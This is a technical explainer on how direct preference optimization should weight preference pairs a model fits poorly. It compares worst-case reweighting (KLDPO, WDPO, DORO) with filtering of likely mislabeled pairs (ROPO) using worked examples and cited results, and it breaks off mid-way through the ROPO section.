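# Hard or Mislabeled: How Direct Preference Optimization Should Weight the Pairs It Fits Worst

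## What makes a preference pair hard to fit

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on choices between pairs of responses. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate reward model on people's choices and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips the reward model. Its training data consist of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. The label may come from a paid annotator, a user or another AI model acting as a judge.

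A trained model ranks most preference pairs the way their labels do, but ranks some the opposite way. The pairs it fits worst include correctly labeled ones it has yet to learn and mislabeled ones. Ideally, a developer would give more weight to the correct pairs and drop the mislabeled ones, but nobody can tell them apart with certainty. Some researchers therefore give badly fitted pairs more weight than DPO does, while others give them less.

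### The loss and its pull

DPO rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a person picks response A over response B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under this formula, people choose each response 50% of the time when the rewards are equal, and choose the higher-reward response 90% of the time when the rewards differ by 2.2. So they sometimes pick the lower-reward response without making a mistake.

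Nobody observes r. DPO reads it off the language model by comparison with a reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, set out the steps. Suppose a developer wants the model π with the highest expected reward, minus β times its drift from the reference model π_ref. The best such model multiplies π_ref(y|x) by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divides by a normalizing constant. Solving for the reward gives

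r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x.

The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in a comparison. What remains is the margin, the model's implicit reward for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one:

m = β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)].

The fit, p = σ(m), is the probability the model gives to the observed label, and the DPO loss is −log p. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so every pair begins at m = 0 and p = 0.5.

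The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)). The gradient for one pair is therefore

−(1 − p) · β · ∇[log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)].

The bracket gives the direction of the update, which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor 1 − p, the pull, scales the pair's contribution to the update. It is large when p is small, so plain DPO already gives more weight to badly fitted pairs. Example A shows how much more, using three pairs with p = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

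| Fit p | Margin m | Loss −log p | Pull 1 − p | Share of total pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 2.303 | 0.9 | 60% |

The worst-fitted pair supplies 60% of the pull, nine times as much as the best-fitted one. These shares describe only the weighting, because the change in the model's parameters also depends on the length of the bracketed gradient, which varies from pair to pair. The extra weight on poorly fitted pairs is limited, because the pull never exceeds 1 even as p falls toward 0 and the loss grows without limit. A pair at p = 0.001 has three times the loss of a pair at 0.1 but only 11% more pull.

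Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this weighting aggressive in *ROPO*, their method for training on unreliable labels. If the label is wrong and the model correctly prefers the other response, the pair gets nearly full weight and pushes the model toward the error.

### Four causes of a low p

A low p means only that the model and the label disagree. At least four quite different situations produce it.

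A pair may be hard to fit because its label records a correct but rare preference. Suppose a user mentions using a screen reader and asks how Chongqing and Chengdu hot pot differ. One response is a plain paragraph, and the other uses headings and bullet points. The annotator picks the paragraph, as would anyone who read the prompt carefully. But in nearly every other pair in the data, the preferred response has headings, so the model gives this label a p of 0.1.

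A correct label can also rest on a difficult distinction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, quote a prompt about finding a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not find generators. If a second response gave a correct method in duller prose, an annotator who knew some number theory would choose it, but a model that hadn't learned the number theory could compare the two answers only by their fluency.

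A pair can also be hard to fit because its label is flipped, so that the worse response is marked as chosen. Another prompt that Zhang and colleagues quote spells out 3 × 9 − 7 in garbled characters. If one response answers 20, the other answers 22, and an annotator picks 22 by mistake, a low p is correct because the right answer is 20.

Other pairs are ambiguous because careful annotators would disagree about them or see no difference. For example, a user asks for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and gets two recipes in passable nonsense verse. The annotator has to pick one, and if the model has come to strongly favor the other, p is low even though neither choice is a mistake.

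The best treatment depends on the cause. Training should raise p on the hot-pot and number-theory pairs, ignore or reverse the arithmetic label, and bring p on the bean recipes to about 0.5 and stop. Yet if all four pairs are at p = 0.1, each has a loss of 2.303 and a pull of 0.9, so we can't tell the cause from the loss alone.

Real pairs are messier than these, and researchers draw the boundaries in different places. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) draws the usual one, treating disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when the task makes annotators draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts disagreement by whether it comes from the data, the task or the annotators, and separately by whether it is random or systematic, because a model can learn only the systematic kind. In *RLHF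 May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add a case that is neither error nor difference of opinion. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they hold no view, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some preference labels are such "non-attitudes". A non-attitude is worse than an ambiguous pair in that more votes from the same people would not reveal a stable split.

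Example B puts numbers on the confusion. It is a single comparison between responses A and B, on which 90% of people prefer A and 10% prefer B. A random flip then reverses each label with probability 0.1; this probability is the flip rate, ε. Chowdhury and colleagues model noise in this order, with an honest Bradley–Terry choice first and a corruption of the record afterwards. So does *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), except that there the chance of a flip depends on the pair. Out of 100 labels one expects:

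| Annotator prefers | Flip | Recorded label | Labels per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | A | 81 |
| A | yes | B | 9 |
| B | no | B | 9 |
| B | yes | A | 1 |

The recorded labels split 82 to 18, and plain DPO, given enough of them, fits that split instead of the true one. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) write the expected loss on such a comparison as an average of the loss under each label, weighted by how often the label occurs. The loss is lowest where the opposing pulls balance. When the model gives A a probability of 0.82, the 82 labels for A each pull with 0.18 and the 18 labels for B each pull the other way with 0.82, for a total of 14.76 in each direction. Liang and colleagues prove that, in general, if the true probability is P and the flip rate is ε, the fitted probability is P + (1 − 2P)ε. Here the flips shrink the margin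 between A and B from 2.20 to 1.52, but A still wins, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

Of the 18 labels for B, nine are honest minority votes and nine are flips. All 18 have the same loss, 1.71, so no rule that uses only the loss can tell them apart. Even knowing the true margin would not fully help. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that one annotation cannot reliably reveal a flip unless the margin is large.

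The number of noisy labels in the example also depends on how noise is defined. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, count a label as noisy when it disagrees with the ground truth, which in their experiments is the ranking by a "gold" reward model. By that definition, 18 of the 100 labels are noisy. Under the model of Chowdhury and colleagues, only the ten flipped labels are.

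### How many labels are wrong

Liang and colleagues put noise in preference data at 20 to 40% for both human and AI annotators, citing seven works. One is the paper by Gao and colleagues. The other six have the same authors as the works in that paper's table of noise rates, so the seven citations add nothing beyond that table. Most of its rows concern AI judges and reward models. Only one concerns people, and it gives a noise rate of 19 to 37% on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chatbots.

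That row goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Gao and colleagues describe it as the share of crowd workers' preferences that are noisy, but the original study measured agreement among 58 labelers, mostly graduate students, whom it classed as experts. They agreed with one another 81% of the time without ties and 63% with ties included, and the 19 and 37 in the table are 100 minus these rates. The table's figure of 15 to 34% for AI judges on MT-Bench is likewise 100 minus GPT-4's rates of agreement with people, 85% and 66%, and neither calculation involves a check against a correct answer.

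A 19% disagreement rate is consistent with very different amounts of error. If every pair had a clear right answer and labelers erred independently, each would have to be wrong about 11% of the time. If nobody erred and opinion divided 89 to 11 on every pair, two labelers would also disagree 19% of the time. Some choices were evidently weakly held, since labelers shown a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases.

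Zhang and colleagues examined the individual votes in two datasets. In MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, preferences diverged on 39% of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators, they diverged on 24% of 12,000. The researchers left out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or a slight difference, then read samples of the rest to find out why annotators disagreed. Length was the most common reason, at 38% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Mistakes in a response, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. Disagreement over a mistake therefore affects between 5 and 6% of all pairs in each dataset, well below 20%, and is the kind of disagreement that most resembles wrong labels. The estimate is rough because it relies on no more than 150 hand-read pairs per dataset, and it misses any error that all the annotators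 shared.

Annotators also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated earlier comparisons after three days, without seeing their first answers, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. Choices of "slightly better" changed so often that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. Again, the changed answers need not be mistakes. Someone with a constant 80% chance of preferring one response in each pair would repeat their earlier choice 68% of the time.

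Estimates from automated audits in 2025 and 2026 vary far more widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that uses a classifier's predictions to flag suspect labels, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF (Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons) and 47.8% of SHP, which draws on Reddit votes. The last figure is more likely a result of the audit's set-up than a true error rate, which would make SHP's labels barely better than coin tosses. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, twice its 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that the classifier judged each response by itself. It is often impossible to tell whether a response was the better of two without seeing the other.

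In *RLTHF* (2025), a model's labels differed from 25% of the original labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers flipped these labels and ran DPO on both the original and the flipped data. Flipping raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model from 51.0 to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4 to 60.2% on TL;DR. They conclude that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled. That is plausible for HH-RLHF but less so for TL;DR, where the gain is under one point. Relabeling by a single model also makes a dataset more uniform, which can make training easier regardless of which labels were correct.

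Stronger judges don't settle how many labels are wrong either. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, had three frontier AI models arbitrate suspect HH-RLHF labels. On test pairs whose labels were judged wrong, models that had been through alignment training also disagreed with the human label 73 to 83% of the time, and 87 to 95% of the time when all three arbitrators agreed. These figures measure agreement among AI models on labels already judged wrong, not the error rate of the whole dataset. Overall, people disagree with each other, or with models, on roughly 20 to 40% of pairs. That range is probably too high as a flip rate for carefully collected data, and the true flip rate for HH-RLHF remains unknown.

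### Ambiguity sets

Wrong labels are one way for training data to misstate what people want. Another is a preference shift, a difference between the preferences in the training data and those of the people the model will serve. Some methods guard against both by considering every data distribution that lies close to the observed one. This collection is the ambiguity set, and worst-case weighting means training on the member of it with the highest loss. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution Q and the observed distribution P,

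KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(i) log[Q(i)/P(i)].

The divergence of Q from P is zero when the two are identical and grows as Q puts weight where P has little. An ambiguity set contains every Q whose divergence from P is below a chosen radius.

In Example A, the observed distribution gives each of the three pairs a weight of one third. Changing the weights to 25, 25 and 50% gives a divergence of 0.059, and putting all the weight on one pair gives a divergence of log 3, about 1.10. In Example B, the observed distribution is the 82:18 split of the labels. The true split, 90:10, has a divergence of 0.025 from it, so a radius slightly above 0.025 includes the true split. The same radius also includes 73:27, which is on the other side of the observed split.

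## The case for giving badly fitted pairs more weight

DPO minimizes the average loss over its training pairs, so each preference counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. Suppose that 5% of the pairs come from people who use screen readers and prefer plain text, and the rest come from people who prefer headings. Model 1 has a loss of 0.2 on the majority's pairs and 2.0 on the screen-reader users' pairs. Model 2 has a loss of 0.3 on both. The average loss is 0.29 for Model 1 and 0.30 for Model 2, so DPO favors Model 1. If screen-reader users later make up 20% of the people the model serves, the averages become 0.56 and 0.30, and Model 1 is much worse.

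Preference shifts of this kind motivate the training method in Xu, Vemuri and colleagues' (2025) *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers collect preference data once, under controlled conditions, but users differ by region, demographic group and language, and their preferences change as their culture changes. Since nobody knows in advance who will use a model, Xu and colleagues train it for the least favorable population among those close to the one in the data. Badly fitted pairs then deserve extra weight because the model does worst when the preferences in those pairs become more common.

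Economists have studied similar choices. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and another holds 100 red and green balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the urn whose mix they know. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this caution into a rule for choosing under a set of plausible probability distributions, which is to pick the option whose lowest expected utility over that set is highest. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) show in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* that worst-case training follows the same rule, with loss in place of utility. They add that the size of the set reflects both how little the chooser knows and how cautious they are. The training data determine neither, so a developer has to choose the radius of the ambiguity set by judgment or by testing on other populations.

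### The worst-case weights

Let ℓ_i = −log p_i be the DPO loss on pair i, θ the model's parameters, P the observed distribution and ρ the radius of the ambiguity set. The objective is

min over θ of [ max over Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ of Σ Q(i) ℓ_i(θ) ].

The inner maximum sets the weights, and the outer minimum trains the model under them. To solve the inner problem, attach a multiplier τ to the limit on the divergence and a multiplier μ to the requirement that the weights sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(i) to zero gives

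ℓ_i − τ(log[Q(i)/P(i)] + 1) − μ = 0,

and therefore

Q(i) = P(i) · exp((ℓ_i − μ − τ)/τ).

The terms in the exponent other than ℓ_i are the same for all pairs and only make the weights sum to 1, so if all pairs start with equal weight, the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓ_i/τ). The multiplier τ acts as a temperature. A small radius corresponds to a large τ, which keeps the weights nearly equal and the objective close to plain DPO, while a τ close to zero puts almost all the weight on the worst-fitted pair.

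Because ℓ = −log p, the factor exp(ℓ/τ) equals p^(−1/τ). The gradient of the worst-case loss treats the weights as fixed, so each pair's pull becomes

p^(−1/τ) · (1 − p).

For τ = 1 this is (1 − p)/p. Example A, with its three pairs at p = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, then looks like this:

| Fit p | Worst-case weight | Pull in DPO | Worst-case pull | Share of worst-case pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1% |
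| 0.5 | 15% | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 0.9 | 9 | 89% |

The worst-fitted pair now has 81 times the pull of the best-fitted one, compared with 9 times in DPO. The pull also no longer has an upper limit. A pair at p = 0.001 has 111 times the pull of a pair at p = 0.1.

Example B, with 82 labels for response A and 18 for B, shows where this weighting leads when people disagree. If the model gives A the probability a, the opposing pulls balance when

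82 · a^(−1/τ) · (1 − a) = 18 · (1 − a)^(−1/τ) · a,

that is, when the odds a/(1 − a) equal (82/18)^(τ/(1+τ)). For τ = 1 the exponent is one half, the odds are 2.13, and a is about 0.68, while plain DPO settles at 0.82. A smaller τ brings a closer to 0.5.

Worst-case weighting therefore always hedges toward an even split. Splits of 90:10 and 73:27 are about equally far from the observed 82:18, but a model at 0.82 has an expected loss of 0.35 on the 90:10 split and 0.61 on the 73:27 split, so the worst case is always the one with a larger minority. In Example B, where the true split was 90:10, hedging moves the model further from that split. If the model will instead serve people who split 60:40, a model at 0.68 is much better than one at 0.82.

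The same calculation holds for every comparison if each has many labels and the model is flexible enough to fit them all separately. Every margin then shrinks by the factor τ/(1 + τ), and no ranking changes. In this idealized case, worst-case weighting has the same effect as raising β, which controls how strongly DPO ties the model to its reference. For τ = 1, β would have to double. Worst-case weighting can change rankings only when comparisons share parameters, as they do in a real language model, where learning that most people like headings affects the answer to someone with a screen reader.

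### KLDPO and WDPO

Xu and colleagues call the KL version KLDPO. Its steps are:

1. Compute the DPO loss of every pair in a batch, which holds 64 or 128 pairs in their experiments.
2. Collect the losses from all the processors and average them. Each processor handles only a few pairs, and an average over those alone would be noisy.
3. Subtract the average from each loss, divide by τ and take the exponential. Pairs with an above-average loss get a value over 1, and the others a value below 1.
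4. Scale these values to sum to 1, multiply each loss by its weight, and add up the products.
5. Update the model on the total, then start again with fresh losses.

The developer sets τ instead of the radius. This penalizes divergence from the observed data without capping it, so the effective radius grows as the losses in a batch spread out. The worst case also covers only the pairs in the batch. If 1% of all pairs express a rare preference, 53% of batches of 64 contain none of them, and in those batches the extra weight goes to other badly fitted pairs.

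*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that also reweights each batch but measures closeness by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights. Under that measure, the worst case moves a fixed amount of weight from the best-fitted pairs to the worst-fitted one. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes robust versions of DPO by whether they let the dataset, the prompts or the preferences vary. *TPO* (2026), for instance, takes the worst case over groups and label flips, while Kim and colleagues take it over the labels alone.

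Every distribution in a KL ambiguity set consists of the same training pairs with different weights, so a preference that no annotator expressed has zero weight, however large the radius. WDPO, the second method of Xu and colleagues, replaces KL with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. The distributions in its ambiguity set can therefore give weight to pairs that resemble the training pairs but are not among them.

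Searching over such pairs directly would be impractical, so Xu and colleagues use an approximation. For small radii, the worst-case loss is close to the ordinary average loss plus a penalty:

average of ℓ_i + ρ · √(average of ‖∇_z ℓ_i‖²).

The gradient ∇_z measures how much the loss changes when the input changes slightly. Because text consists of discrete tokens, the paper computes the gradient on the embeddings, the vectors into which the model first converts the tokens. In practice, the paper drops the square root and adds ρ‖∇_z ℓ_i‖² to each pair's loss. The justification given is that √x is less than x, which is true only for x above 1.

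WDPO gives every pair the same weight in the DPO loss and adds a penalty that makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input. The penalty depends on fit, since the input gradient of a pair contains the factor 1 − p, but it doesn't produce weights as steep as KLDPO's. So results for WDPO are weak evidence on whether badly fitted pairs should count for more.

Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) for both worst-case methods and n^(−1/2) for DPO, where n is the number of pairs. At these rates, halving the error takes 16 times as much data for worst-case training and four times as much for DPO. Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, found a gap in the proofs. The proofs bound the error of the loss at a fixed parameter setting, then apply that bound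 to the setting that training selects from the data. That step requires a bound that holds for all settings at once. Sahu and Wells supply the missing argument and improve the rate for both methods to roughly that of DPO, so the extra data requirement came from the method of proof. All these results assume a simplified, log-linear model. They describe how fast training approaches the worst-case optimum and don't establish that future users will fall inside the ambiguity set.

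### Tests under simulated shifts

Xu and colleagues ran three sets of experiments, on GPT-2 from 2019 and on Llama models from 2024. All three used a reward model instead of human annotators.

In the emotion experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to score short texts for emotions such as anger and fear. They had GPT-2 write two completions for each four-token prompt and labeled the pairs by a mixture of the two scores, with 10% of the weight on anger and 90% on fear. They then evaluated the trained models on mixtures with more weight on anger. DPO did best near the training mixture but got much worse as the weight on anger increased, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable and overtook it. A worst-case method should behave this way, giving up a little on the training population to lose less on others. The plots don't show whether KLDPO learned more about anger or only favored fear less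 strongly, as it would under the hedging in Example B.

For the second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote two responses to each prompt from HelpSteer2. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives, labeled the pairs using an equal mixture of two objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity. Xu and colleagues repeated this with three such mixtures and graded the models on five individual objectives, three of which weren't used in training. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five in every case. One mixture combined correctness and helpfulness, which were also among the five tests, so the robust methods won even on objectives that the training labels directly reflected. Protection against a shift doesn't explain those gains. DPO may have overfitted in its four passes over the data, in which case other ways of restraining it might have worked equally well.

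The third experiment has the most detailed results. For each prompt, the Llama models wrote ten responses, and the pair consisted of the ones that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. Xu and colleagues tested the trained models on six benchmarks from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. Accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Benchmark | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
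| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| MUSR (multistep reasoning over stories) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The gains on IFEval and MATH are large. IFEval scores also rose at the smaller sizes, from 0.55 to 0.74 for the 3B model and from 0.48 to as much as 0.56 for the 1B model. On MUSR, KLDPO lost 8 to 10 points at 8B, nearly all of them on the object placement and team allocation tasks.

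These benchmarks measure ability rather than agreement with a different group of people, so they test preference shift only loosely. The comparison also omits the model's scores before preference training. At 8B, DPO scored 0.03 on MATH, below the 0.08 it reached with both smaller models, and its IFEval score fell from 0.62 after two passes over the data to 0.53 after four. DPO probably damaged the 8B model, and KLDPO may have done well mainly by damaging it less.

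The settings are one possible cause. All the Llama runs used β = 0.01, which ties a model only weakly to its reference. In the idealized case above, KLDPO with τ = 0.005 acts like DPO with a β about 200 times as large. Real training is far from that ideal, but a DPO run with a higher β would have been a useful check. Xu and colleagues instead varied how long DPO trained.

The temperatures also make the experiments hard to compare. A pair at m = 0 and a pair at m = −0.1 differ in loss by only 0.05. At τ = 0.1, which Xu and colleagues used for a 1B model, the second pair gets 1.7 times the weight of the first. At τ = 0.005, it gets about 28,000 times as much. If the 8B runs applied the formula exactly, a few pairs in each batch received most of the weight.

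Sahu and Wells later reused the emotion and ArmoRM tests for DRO-REBEL, their family of worst-case methods, and report that it outperformed both DPO and earlier robust methods. DRO-REBEL learns from the numerical difference between two rewards, which contains more information than a label, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

None of the experiments by Xu and colleagues injects wrong labels. If they sampled the emotion labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, as their description suggests, some labels favor the lower-scoring completion, but the formula gives that completion some chance of being preferred, so these labels are not flips. In the leaderboard experiment, each pair consists of the best and worst of ten responses, so close calls are rare. In the first two experiments, the same reward model labels the pairs and grades the results, so its mistakes never count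 as errors. These conditions favor KLDPO because a high loss seldom means that the label is wrong. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) later tested KLDPO on data with flipped labels.

### Wrong labels in the high-loss tail

In data labeled by people, a model that has learned anything useful will disagree with many of the wrong labels. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 1,000 pairs have flipped labels, and call the pairs with the highest losses the tail. If 70% of the flipped pairs and 15% of the 900 clean ones fall in the tail, the tail holds 70 flipped and 135 clean pairs. Wrong labels then make up 34% of the tail, compared with 10% of the whole dataset.

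If every pair in the tail has p = 0.1 and every other pair has p = 0.8, the flipped pairs supply 20% of the total weight in DPO and 31% under worst-case weighting with τ = 1. The share from clean pairs in the tail, which worst-case training is meant to help, rises from 35% to 59%. With these numbers, most of the extra weight still goes to correct labels. With everything else unchanged, flipped and clean pairs would be equally common in the tail at a flip rate of about 18%, and at 20%, 54% of the tail would be wrong.

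*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem before DPO existed, using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The study trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases, once with the ordinary average loss and once with each of two worst-case methods. One of these, CVaR, trains only on a chosen fraction of the cases, those with the highest losses. The study measured accuracy overall and in the worst-off of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex.

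On the original data, both worst-case methods did worse than ordinary training, even for the worst-off group, and their accuracy fluctuated from one pass to the next. Their losses fell steadily, so optimization wasn't the problem. Zhai and colleagues then trained a model in the ordinary way, deleted the 200 cases with the highest losses, and repeated this until 1,000 cases were gone. On the remaining data, the worst-case methods performed well and stably. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training did only slightly worse, while the worst-case methods became much less accurate and unstable again.

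The test with flipped labels is more convincing because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. Deleting the highest-loss cases also deletes correct cases that are hard to predict, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledge, and any method that concentrates on the highest losses will be more stable once those cases are gone. Neither test involved a language model or preference pairs, but the mechanism requires only that wrong labels tend to have high losses.

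### Dropping the highest losses first

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, also called DORO, is to assume that a share ε of the data is bad, drop that share of each batch with the highest losses, and take the worst case over the rest. They tested it on COMPAS, on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity. Accuracies for the worst-off group, in percent, were:

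| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Results on CelebA give some support for worst-case training even without DORO, which removes the highest losses. CVaR raised accuracy for the worst-off group by more than 12 points, though overall accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. Zhai and colleagues estimate that only about 0.5% of the CelebA data is bad, so the examples with the highest losses probably have mostly correct labels. On COMPAS and CivilComments, CVaR did no better than ordinary training unless DORO was used. The researchers chose the settings and final models by their accuracy on the worst-off group, which requires group labels that a developer may not have. They tried several ways of choosing without those labels and found none satisfactory.

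Dropping pairs can also remove the ones that worst-case training is meant to protect. In the example with 1,000 pairs, dropping the 100 pairs with the highest losses would remove all 70 flipped pairs in the tail if those 70 had the highest losses of all. If flipped and clean pairs were evenly mixed throughout the tail, it would remove about 34 flipped and 66 clean pairs, and the rest of the tail would still be 34% wrong. Zhai and colleagues saw a related effect on CelebA, where the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data. Accuracy for the worst-off group peaked when they dropped 0.5% of the data and declined when they dropped more.

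Their theory has a similar limit. Their bound on the worst-off group's loss is always at least (3σ/α)·√(ε/(1 − ε)), where α is the smallest group's share of the data, ε is the share of the data that is bad, and σ² bounds the average squared loss. If the smallest group is 5% of the data and 10% of the data is bad, the bound is at least 20σ, which is too large to be useful.

Bariletto and colleagues likewise add a filter for poorly fitting observations to their worst-case method. The filter and the worst-case training serve different aims. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) describes robust statistics, which includes such filters, as an attempt to recover the original distribution from corrupted data, in which some error usually remains however much data one collects. Worst-case training starts from the observed distribution and prepares the model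 for others nearby.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that a method should treat contamination and population shift separately, because contamination happens before training and the shift comes after it. An ambiguity set drawn around contaminated data mixes the two. They also warn that sets based on f-divergences, such as KL, can amplify the influence of outliers. In their formulation, the ambiguity set surrounds the clean distribution, which the algorithm must estimate from data in which an adversary has replaced a share ε of the points.

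They prove that their algorithm's worst-case loss is within an amount proportional to √ε of the best possible, so cutting the contamination ε from 10% to 2.5% halves the error bound. The proof covers losses that are convex functions of a linear score. It doesn't cover DPO on a language model, because the margin isn't linear in the model's parameters. The algorithm also uses a Wasserstein ambiguity set, which turns the worst case into a penalty on the size of the parameters, much as WDPO turns it into a penalty on sensitivity. The algorithm protects against both wrong labels and a later shift without giving badly fitted examples any extra weight.

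## The case for giving badly fitted pairs less weight

A label that contradicts a well-trained model is often more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability P, and a random flip reverses each label with probability ε. Honest labels for B then make up a share (1 − P)(1 − ε) of all labels, and flipped labels from people who preferred A make up Pε. The flipped labels outnumber the honest ones whenever P is greater than 1 − ε. In Example B, where P is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the two are equally common. With the same ε, 92% of the labels for B would be flips if P were 0.99, but only 14% would be if P were 0.6.

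DPO gives the most weight to the pairs the model fits worst. If most of those pairs have flipped labels, giving them less weight would bring the model closer to what people want.

The argument works only if the model is already right about most comparisons. In the hot-pot example, the model's disagreement with the label is no evidence that the label is wrong, because the model has learned that people like headings but hasn't learned that screen-reader users often don't.

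Early in training, a model has learned too little for its disagreement with a label to be strong evidence that the label is wrong. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reweights individual tokens, derives a condition under which lower weights help. If every label has the same chance of being flipped, a small reduction in weight brings the gradient closer to what clean labels would give when the flip rate exceeds the average pull on correctly labeled pairs. At the start every pull is 0.5, so no flip rate below one half meets the condition. With 20% of labels flipped, the average fit on correctly labeled pairs must first rise above 0.8. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so lower weights may help sooner.

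### How ROPO filters its data

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, discards the worst-fitted pairs and weakens the pull of bad fits among the rest. The developer chooses a share d of the N training pairs to discard, and ROPO solves

min over θ and w of (1/N) Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ), with 0 ≤ w_i ≤ 1 and Σ w_i = (1 − d)N.

ROPO uses a form of best-case weighting, choosing the weights that make the loss lowest, while worst-case training chooses those that make it highest. ROPO's filter removes the pairs with the highest losses, whereas CVaR, the worst-case method in the DORO experiments, trains only on the cases with the highest losses.

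For a fixed model, the total weighted loss is lowest when the (1 − d)N pairs with the lowest losses get a weight of 1 and the others get 0. This is because moving weight from a pair with a higher loss to one with a lower loss always reduces the total, and no weight can exceed 1. In Example A, the losses are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303. If d is one third, the weights must add up to 2. Equal weights of two thirds give a total of 2.07, while weights of 1, 1 and 0 give 0.80.

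ROPO alternates between training the model on the kept pairs with the pair weights fixed, and recomputing the losses with the model fixed to again discard the pairs with the highest losses. If neither step raises the objective, its value must converge, since it can't fall below zero. ROPO may still reach a poor solution, because training on the kept pairs tends to lower their losses further below those of the discarded pairs, so pairs wrongly kept or discarded early on can stay that way.

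This kind of filter leaves many wrong labels in the data. If 40% of the labels are flipped and ROPO discards 20% of the pairs, a quarter of the remaining labels are wrong even if every discarded pair had a flipped label. Like DORO, the filter also discards correctly labeled pairs with high losses.

Each discarded pair also takes its prompt with it. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which a filter might remove because the label on its responses is wrong. ROPO therefore replaces discarded pairs through rejection sampling:

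1. The model writes K new responses to the prompt. K is 3 in the experiments.
2. ROPO pairs each new response with each of the two original ones and labels the original as chosen, which makes 2K candidate pairs.
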